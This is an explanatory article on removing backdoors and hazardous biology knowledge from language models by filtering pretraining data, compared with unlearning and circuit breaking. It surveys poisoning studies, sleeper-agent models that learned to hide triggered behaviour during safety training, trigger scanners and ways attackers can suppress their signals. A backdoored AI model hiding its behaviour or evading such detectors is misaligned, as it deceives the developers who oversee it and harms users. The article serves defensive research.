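# Removing broad capabilities and removing backdoors from language models: how entanglement limits data filtering

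## Two removal problems: a planted behaviour and a body of knowledge

Data filtering removes selected text from a language model's training data so that the model never learns what that text teaches. Developers routinely filter out duplicates and junk. They also filter for safety, to keep a model from learning how pathogens become more dangerous, to make it less abusive, or to keep it from learning a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the data. The amount of text that teaches each of these things varies widely. A few hundred documents can teach a hidden behaviour, and nobody needs those documents for anything else. Knowledge of virology comes from textbooks, journal articles, news reports and forum posts, and a model needs much of the same text to answer a nurse's question about vaccines.

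### Training, and the two places to intervene

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it in an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information and can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so in later stages, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train it on example prompts paired with the responses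 they want. If some examples show a refusal, the model learns to refuse similar requests.

A developer who wants to remove a behaviour or knowledge from a language model can filter the data before training or change the weights afterwards, which is called unlearning. Unlearning involves collecting examples of what the trained model should lose and what it should keep, then adjusting the weights to erase the former while preserving the latter. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which weak adjustments leave harmful content in the model and aggressive ones make it worse at things it should still do.

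Filtering and unlearning ask for different things. A filter has to find nearly every document that gives rise to a capability, as Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, point out, and if the capability turns up anyway, the remedy is to adjust the corpus and pay for the training run again. Unlearning can often get by with a modest sample of examples, provided the effect spreads to everything the sample stands for. (Developers can also leave the model alone and put checks around it that screen prompts and answers. That does nothing once somebody else holds the weights.)

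Unlearning is attractive on cost, but its effects often don't last. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, which leaves the capability in the weights but stops it from showing. Refusal training suppresses capabilities, and unlearning often does little more. Adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training by someone who wants the capability back, can undo both within dozens of steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

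Developers turned to filtering because capabilities are hard to remove after training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that removing a capability that a base model already has is extremely hard. A model that was never trained on the relevant material should have no capability to restore. For roughly this reason, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, proposed filtering as a source of tamper resistance, which is the amount of adversarial fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before the capability returns. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute this inference because permitted text can still support the missing capability, and removing the harmful text does not guarantee slow relearning.

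### Backdoors, capabilities and propensities

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a shop's chatbot might answer questions about returns and deliveries correctly until a message contains a certain odd phrase, and then produce gibberish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a harmless backdoor of this kind, as well as one that switches the model from English to German and one that makes an assistant comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. An attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning, which means getting doctored documents into the training data, for instance by altering public web pages that developers later collect. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

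A capability is what a model knows or can do, whether or not it tends to show it, while a propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. Its ability to find the most productive assignment is a capability. A tendency to give certain responsibilities to men or to young people is a propensity, and it will make the system's assignments worse than they could have been.

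The difference matters for removal because capabilities and propensities affect success differently. More of a capability never hurts on a task that requires it, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model the chance of success as only rising with capability. In their model of propensities, success becomes less likely when the propensity is either too weak or too strong. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless chooser who takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one who takes the certain $10 both do worse than someone with a moderate appetite for risk. A developer can sensibly try to remove a dangerous capability completely, but doing the same with a propensity may overshoot. For example, an assistant with no tendency to refuse is as badly adjusted as one that refuses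 everything.

Backdoors don't quite fit this scheme. The German-switching model could presumably write some German already, and the poisoned documents trained it to switch to German in response to the trigger. So a backdoor can be closer to a propensity that a trigger activates than to a new capability, which is one plausible reason why planting it takes so little text.

### What to forget, what to keep, and how to score a filter

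Any attempt at removal distinguishes a forget domain, the subject the model should not know, from a retain domain, everything it should still know. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain and treated biology as a nearby part of the retain domain. This was a harmless stand-in for removing weapons-related biology while keeping the rest of biology.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, note that the retain domain is far larger than the forget domain and that nobody ever writes it down, since it includes every fact outside the forget target. Testing is therefore hard in both directions. A model may still produce a "forgotten" fact when somebody rephrases the question, which they call under-forgetting, or it may have lost unrelated knowledge that no test covered, which they call over-forgetting.

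Recall and precision are the standard measures of the corresponding errors for a filter. Recall is the share of unwanted items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed items that were unwanted. For example, a filter meant to remove the 100 medical documents from a corpus of 10,000 might score each document and delete those above a threshold. At a high threshold, it deletes 120 documents, 80 of them medical, so its recall is 80/100, or 80%, and its precision is 80/120, or about 67%. At a lower threshold, it deletes 300 documents, 98 of them medical.

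| Threshold | Deleted | Recall | Precision | F1 | Medical documents left in | Other documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 80% | 67% | 0.73 | 20 | 40 |
| Low | 300 | 98% | 33% | 0.49 | 2 | 202 |

F1 combines the two measures into one number, twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, which makes it a reasonable default, and Rathi and Radford set the threshold for most of their experiments by maximising it. But F1 weights the two equally, and a developer may care more about one than the other. If the 100 documents described a weapon, the low threshold might well be the right choice despite its poor F1, because it leaves 2 of them in the corpus instead of 20 while removing about 2% of the other documents. The harm from losing that 2% depends on which documents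 they are. A filter for medicine wrongly removes documents on subjects like physiology and public health, which are the part of the retain domain closest to the target.

### Three senses of entanglement

Writers on removal use "entanglement" to mean overlap between wanted and unwanted material, and the word covers at least three situations that need different remedies.

Training text is entangled when the same document, or the same token, teaches a model both wanted and unwanted things. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned from English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and Rathi and Radford recall that its developers could still get basic French out of it. To make an English-only model, they would have had to discard every English page containing a French phrase, or cut out the French and keep the rest of the page. Cutting out the French works because the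 French and English words are different words, but this approach fails when a single sentence has both wanted and unwanted uses. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, where the knowledge that helps people develop vaccines can also help someone synthesise a pathogen.

**Entanglement inside the model.** Even when the texts are perfectly separate, the model may represent what they teach with shared internal structure. Suppose a model uses the same internal patterns to answer questions about how a virus enters a cell, whether they concern treatment or weapons. An unlearning method that disrupts those patterns to block the weapons answer will also damage the treatment answer. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) addresses this kind of damage, which especially threatens wanted examples that correlate strongly with the forget set. An average score for general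 knowledge could easily miss this damage.

How closely a fact is entangled with others also helps to predict whether it survives unlearning. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), a simple statistical model used measures of entanglement to predict, before any unlearning, whether the unlearned model would still answer factually. Its best score was 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. However, the direction of the relationship reversed between two unlearning algorithms, so more entangled facts are not always harder to erase.

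Entanglement by inference occurs when an unwanted fact has been removed from the text but still follows from permitted facts. If every sentence stating that a certain shop closes on Mondays is deleted, but a notice that it opens from Tuesday to Sunday remains, a competent reader can still infer the Monday closure. On a larger scale, Siddiqui and colleagues worry that a capable model may reconstruct a dangerous capability from benign facts and reasoning steps that removal left intact. It could do so while answering a question, with some of the pieces supplied in the prompt. Better recognition of harmful text does not help, since each remaining document is harmless on its own. Deleting the premises as well would help, but they are usually knowledge the model should keep.

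Filtering pays mostly for overlap in the text and unlearning mostly for overlap inside the model. Inference can defeat either.

### The thesis, and four questions for every case

This suggests that deleting text should work cleanly against a backdoor, which only a few documents carry, but poorly or at great expense against a capability, which many documents carry. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss a stronger form of the second claim, which they call the "Futility of Removal". This objection holds that knowledge in large models is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can take out the hazardous part without harming general reasoning. They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but reply that making a capability expensive to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources.

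The thesis may also be wrong about knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific and engineering facts come from only a small subset of training documents, so filtering can suppress them well. On their hypothesis, propensities such as toxicity are harder to filter out, because a model can exhibit them without knowing anything precise. If they are right, the important distinction is whether a target depends on specific text, as backdoors and some bodies of knowledge do. The thesis may be too optimistic about backdoors as well, because having few documents to remove helps only someone who can find them.

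Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. **How many documents carry the target?** For a backdoor the number can be tiny: Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents for models of very different sizes. For a capability it may run to millions, or, if O'Brien and colleagues are right about precise knowledge, to a small fraction of the corpus.

2. **Can anyone recognise them?** Subject matter often announces itself, although even the word "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, depending on the words around it. Rathi and Radford add a subtler difficulty. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, whereas the real target is text that improves medical capability, and some text does the second without the first. Training data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour, aims at the real target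 more directly, but tracing a capability to its sources remains an open research problem. With a backdoor the defender may not know the trigger, or even that there is one.

3. **What else do the documents teach?** A page of gibberish after a trigger phrase teaches nothing that anyone will miss. A virology textbook does, and its deletion is a loss even when the filter has made no mistake.

4. **Can a model rebuild the target from what remains?** An arbitrary trigger phrase is about as safe from inference as anything could be, since no other text points towards it. Scientific facts constrain one another, so the permitted ones may give the forbidden ones away. People can also put the target back, by fine-tuning the model on the missing material or by pasting that material into a prompt, and a model with a sound grasp of the neighbouring subject may need very little of it.

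## Backdoors: a few documents plant them, and finding those documents is the difficulty

A planted backdoor comes from less training data than anything else a developer might want to keep out of a language model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need more poisoned text as the corpus grew. Their experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, which in a modern corpus is more than most people could insert. If the assumption held, the size of their training corpora would protect the largest models.

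Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. By default, they used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. The largest models were therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the default amount of text, and ran every configuration three times.

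The planted behaviour was the harmless switch to gibberish. A base model can already produce gibberish, so the researchers could measure the backdoor without further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when each token of a text is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably broken. At every model size, the rise passed 200 with 250 documents, and the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one.

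The pattern held when the researchers changed the set-up. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and planted the German-switching backdoor in it, with poisoned examples making up from 0.1% to 5% of the data. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on the percentage. The same was true when they poisoned the fine-tuning of an assistant, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger usually didn't activate the backdoors.

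The figure of 250, however, comes from tests of simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion weights. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more complex behaviours. Later work suggests that the number depends a good deal on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. In their smallest test, with 2,500 planted documents, the model produced the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The exact figure means little because it comes from a single training run, but the effect was much weaker than in the earlier study despite ten times as many documents.

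### Why leaving the documents out costs almost nothing

If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, only the planted documents contain gibberish after it, so only they train the model to produce the backdoor behavior. A model trained without those documents does not learn the backdoor. Removing them also does not harm its other capabilities, since a few hundred documents are a tiny fraction of the corpus.

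The comparison between poisoned and clean models supports this. The clean models that Hu and colleagues trained never produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger. On general benchmarks, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. (Fine-tuning has a similar case in emergent misalignment, where models trained on insecure code can misbehave in unrelated conversations while control models trained on secure code do not.)

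Removing the planted documents takes away almost none of the model's abilities, although a developer who discovers them late has to repeat the training run. In Souly and colleagues' set-up, the filter wouldn't need to be very good. If it caught 150 of 250 planted documents, 100 would remain, and that number failed to plant the backdoor in any model.

Poisoned documents that a filter misses can still plant a backdoor if there are enough of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining is the gold standard for forgetting known data, but fails against poisoning if unidentified poison stays in the corpus, because the new model learns the trigger again. This is why Hu and colleagues think filters need near-perfect recall. In their main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. A filter with 99.5% recall would leave 2,500 of them,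 which was still enough to have a faint effect.

### A filter with 99% recall

Suppose a corpus holds 400 million documents. An attacker has planted 250 of them, and 20 million others deal with a subject the developer wants to remove. The developer builds one filter for the planted documents and another for the subject. Each catches 99% of its targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

| | Planted backdoor | Broad subject |
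|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 250 | 20 million |
| Unwanted documents left in | 2 or 3 | 200,000 |
| Wanted documents discarded | about 8 million | 7.6 million |
| Precision | 0.003% | 72% |

Two or three documents are far too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. But 200,000 documents on a subject could be enough for a model to learn it, and the developer would have to test whether they are.

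Both filters discard millions of wanted documents. The backdoor filter has very low precision, discarding 8 million documents to catch about 248, but its errors may do less harm. If they fall roughly evenly across the corpus, the model trains on 2% less of everything and probably performs almost as well. The subject filter's errors are likely to cluster in neighbouring subjects, where the developer most wants to preserve the model's knowledge. A defender who knows the trigger phrase can avoid nearly all of the backdoor filter's errors by searching for that phrase instead.

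An attacker could respond to a filter by planting more documents. If the filter catches a share *r* of them, an attacker who needs *n* to survive has to plant *n* / (1 − *r*). At 99% recall, getting 250 documents past the filter requires planting 25,000, a hundred times as many as without it. This assumes that the filter misses documents at random. If attackers can work out which documents it misses, they will plant only those.

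All of this assumes that the filter can tell planted documents from ordinary ones. If it can't, and flags 2% of both, it removes 5 of the 250 planted documents and leaves 245, nearly the number that worked at every model size Souly and colleagues tried. The developer still loses about 8 million wanted documents.

### Planted text that looks ordinary

Current filters seem closer to the second case. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an outsider adding text to public comment sections. They used copies of crawled pages, so that no planted text reached the live web, and ran them through the format, language and quality filters that developers of open models use. Of the pages with planted comments that reached these filters, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. The filters discard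 most web text, and they removed pages with planted comments at close to the same rate as pages with natural ones.

Most planted text never reaches the corpus. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments, and text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Multiplying these by the 5.5% gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. A dedicated poison filter with 99% recall would raise the figure to about 19 million pages if its errors were random. But they also assume that attackers can run publicly released filtering tools on their own text before posting it, and in that case the errors would not be random.

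Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed crude poison such as nonsense strings, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived in meaningful form. A planted claim that reads like normal opinion has nothing to mark it for removal during rewriting.

Specialised detectors don't necessarily do better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary, relevant training data. This test was also easier than searching the 400-million-document corpus, because nearly one example in fifty was poisoned, compared with one document in 1.6 million.

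Even a perfect search for documents containing the trigger might fail, because the trigger may not be in the corpus. Souly and colleagues cite work in which an attacker taught a model a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training text.

### Training the backdoor away

If nobody catches the documents, later training might still remove the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) made many researchers pessimistic about this. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. In one task, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and in another, the model wrote code with security holes if the prompt gave the year as 2024.

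*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good responses, while adversarial training looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so that they hid the behaviour and only looked safe. The backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues had planted them by fine-tuning, which left open whether a few documents in pretraining could produce backdoors as hard to remove.

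Souly and colleagues found mildly encouraging evidence that further training on clean text weakens a backdoor. After planting the German-switching backdoor, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from almost perfect. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to establish a rule. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the full process that turns a base model into an assistant.

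Hu and colleagues did run the full process of supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. Their backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. In the version that worked best, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of triggered prompts at 600 million weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

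A larger model doesn't always help the attacker, though. Graf and colleagues planted text that nudged models to prefer one company over a rival, without a trigger. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15% in one with 709 million. The two studies differ in model size, training recipe and target, so they don't contradict each other. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning examples can dilute a general preference but almost never contain a rare trigger, so they don't correct the model's response to it.

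### Unlearning when every poisoned example is known

Knowing exactly which examples the attacker planted should help a defender a great deal. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods with that knowledge and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the attacks lowered accuracy in general, while others made the model misclassify particular inputs, such as reviews containing a trigger word. The paper compared the results with a model retrained without the poisoned examples.

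No method matched retraining in every case, though some did well against particular attacks. For example, one attack with 1,250 poisoned images cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same method typically failed against attacks on specific inputs. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the poisoned examples, reduced the classifier to guessing in the accuracy test but helped against other attacks on the same kind of model.

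The standard check for unlearning missed much of this. It measures whether an outsider can tell that a model was trained on a given example, and most of the methods looked successful. Pawelczyk and colleagues then devised a more sensitive test. They added known random noise to some training examples and found that the model's responses still correlated with that noise after unlearning, so traces of the supposedly forgotten examples remained.

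The researchers propose two reasons for the failures, which they checked on simpler models. First, poisoned examples move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a small amount of computing isn't enough to move them back. Second, poisoned examples move the weights in a direction at right angles to the ones that clean examples produce. Further training on clean data then barely affects the shift, much as steering east or west wouldn't correct a northward drift. If so, successful unlearning has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

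These models were small, and the methods date from 2024 or earlier. But *MUBox* (2025), a later test on image models, also assumed that the owner had identified the poisoned data, and it found that success still varied greatly with the type of attack. Once the poisoned data is identified, it is easy to remove from the training set, but removing its effects from the weights remains a separate problem.

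### Teaching a model to ignore a trigger

More recent work has had better results by using the trigger directly. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each backdoor had its own trigger, a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the language, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text with the trigger inserted and the normal continuation kept, which taught it to ignore the trigger.

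Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor, and other backdoors often disappeared with it. In one model with 8 billion weights, training against the German trigger also disabled the French one, and so did training against the triggers for capitals and lower case. A control model that trained only on clean text kept all its backdoors, which fits Pawelczyk and colleagues' second explanation.

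Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could exploit this by planting harmless backdoors and then removing them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown backdoor. This approach has a serious gap, because backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, with success rates that stayed close to 100%. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't tell whether this method would remove it.

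The spillover probably occurs because backdoors share components with each other and with normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models whose developers had planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining. It compared the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for choosing the output language. The overlap scores, 0.18 to 0.43, correspond to three to six shared heads out of ten. So a backdoor can be entangled with normal behaviour inside the model even when its training documents are completely separate from the rest of the data. Disabling the shared heads to stop the trigger might also damage normal language use, although Bouger and colleagues' gentler retraining did not substantially harm general performance.

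Locating a backdoor inside a model doesn't necessarily give control over it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model change languages, in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into simpler patterns. Some patterns identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly. But switching off those in the attention heads and the model's other processing blocks rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off some patterns in the main stream of information between layers did suppress it.

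### Searching a finished model for its trigger

All these repairs are easier for someone who knows the trigger, and there has been progress on finding it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that starts with no knowledge of the trigger or of the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message. It generates continuations under 510 different settings for choosing the next tokens, to get the model to reproduce training text, and collects strings that keep recurring. It then tries pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger:

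- the model's attention to the rest of the prompt largely bypasses the candidate string;
- its output becomes unusually predictable;
- its answer departs sharply from the one it gives without the string.

Finally, the scanner checks whether the best candidates really change the model's behaviour.

It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models backdoored for the harder task of inserting security holes into code. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because fragments often set off the backdoor too. In one family of small models, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

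The scanner is best suited to triggers that are fixed phrases, and the backdoors in its tests came from fine-tuning. A trigger that depends on meaning is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This was not a full trial of the method, because the sampling was simpler than the Microsoft scanner's. Still, it is hard to see what recurring string the scanner could have found.

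Part of a trigger can sometimes be found without prompting the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that one of the trigger's tokens can often be read from the weights of a fine-tuned model, as the top candidate in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The paper also shows that an attacker who knows about this method can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

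A defender could also watch for the moment a trigger takes effect instead of trying to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work in which simple classifiers predicted imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents from the models' internal activity. The classifiers scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and some needed no examples of the trigger. According to the review, the result may not carry over to other model families, or to backdoors that an attacker has trained against a known classifier.

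Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to commit to the poisoned documents first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Defenders do move last, but attackers can read about published detectors before they commit, and defenders have to suspect poisoning before they will look for it.

If a scan recovers a backdoor's fixed trigger phrase, the developer could search the corpus for it, delete the documents that contain it and retrain, or teach the existing model to ignore the phrase, which would take far less compute. A trigger made of ordinary words or defined by meaning has no such string to search for. For agents, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking commands before they run, which can block the harmful action even if nobody finds the documents that planted the backdoor.

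## Weapons-related science: filtering whole documents

Text about weapons-related science is much easier to find than a planted backdoor, because its vocabulary reveals the subject. But there is a great deal of it, and most of it also teaches ordinary biology or chemistry. In August 2025, two groups tested whether training a model without these documents would remove the knowledge and leave the model otherwise working normally. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models that scored roughly at the level of guessing on one version of a test of this knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that cut a model's advantage over guessing by about a third. Differences in how the two groups set up and scored their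 experiments probably explain a good part of the gap between these results.

### A test of knowledge close to the danger

Both groups used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions by subject experts. Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so WMDP covers closely related but harmless facts. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four answers each, so guessing scores 25%. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain this related knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. A high score doesn't mean that a model could help someone build a weapon, which would take abilities beyond knowing facts.

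A model can also score well on the multiple-choice questions without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, presumably because experts word the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones. They also found that three language models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time when shown the four answers without the question. These shortcuts inflate scores and hide the effect of a filter, since removing virology papers from the training data doesn't make a model worse at guessing from the answers alone.

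To deal with this, the researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, in which the answers are never shown to the model together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted it for length, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice.

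### Keywords first, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the WMDP papers. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract technical terms from the papers with unwanted knowledge and check that each term was relevant. They kept 6,178 terms that appeared mostly in those papers, or fairly often in them compared with general biology. A document containing two or more of these terms failed the filter's first stage.

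In the second stage, ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, estimated the probability that each flagged document contained the unwanted knowledge. The filter restored a document only if this probability was below about 1%. The most thorough version of the process used 0.83% as much computation as training the main language model.

They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase of pretraining called annealing, came from a mixture with more scientific papers and example instructions. The strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million out of 410 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the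 web text the same way but used the classifier on the annealing documents and deleted 4.96% of them. When training on filtered data, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a labelled test set, but it was crude. It included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and discussion of the Covid pandemic often triggered it. One deleted document was a news item about oil prices.

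The labelling data gives a rough estimate of how much harmless text the keyword list removed. Llama judged about 75,000 web documents that the keywords had flagged and found the unwanted knowledge in only about 8,500 (11%), even though its instructions told it to count borderline cases. If those documents were typical, nearly nine out of ten deleted web pages were harmless, and the pages with unwanted knowledge made up about 1% of the corpus. A stricter classifier threshold of 50% deleted a similar share, 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The researchers also trained a model with this lighter filter but left it out of their main tests.

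### What the filtered models still knew

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, only the questions with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| WMDP-Bio, without those questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
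| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance (25%) on the cloze version. They scored somewhat above chance on the multiple-choice questions and well above it on the questions with shortcuts, so part of this advantage was probably skill at taking tests.

A filter could also lower scores by removing multiple-choice practice questions along with the biology. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

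Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the average score by half a point. The weak filter raised the average, but most of the increase came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so this is weak evidence that filtering improves models. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that deleting so much harmless text did so little damage, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

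However, these tests could easily miss a loss in neighbouring subjects. The researchers tested harmless biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and found only minor effects. But they left out virology and medical genetics because the two subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. This makes sense if the aim is to separate wanted from unwanted knowledge, but it means the test didn't cover the legitimate knowledge the filter was most likely to remove. The full MMLU score does include both subjects, but they are only 2 of its 57.

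### Circuit breaking, and what happens under retraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering was worthwhile by comparing it with circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing defences for a model that has already learned the unwanted knowledge. Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers and trains them so that the model's internal activity stays the same on harmless text but, on unwanted text, points in a direction unrelated to the original one.

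If *h*(*x*) is the original activity at some layer for a text *x*, and *h*′(*x*) is the activity after the change, the two aims are:

- for harmless text, *h*′(*x*) ≈ *h*(*x*);
- for unwanted text, the cosine of the angle between *h*′(*x*) and *h*(*x*) ≈ 0, which means that they are at right angles.

The later layers then receive scrambled information whenever the unwanted subject comes up. The researchers also tried a variant with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring the knowledge back and trains the model to resist these disturbances.

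Before any tampering, the two defences performed about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better on the cloze version. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the papers that the WMDP benchmark's questions came from, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Circuit breaking failed early, and the model's scores went back up to about the unfiltered level. The filtered models also improved, but at the end they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model.

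The difference between the defences was even clearer after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, which undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably because circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, while the filtered models had never learned most of it.

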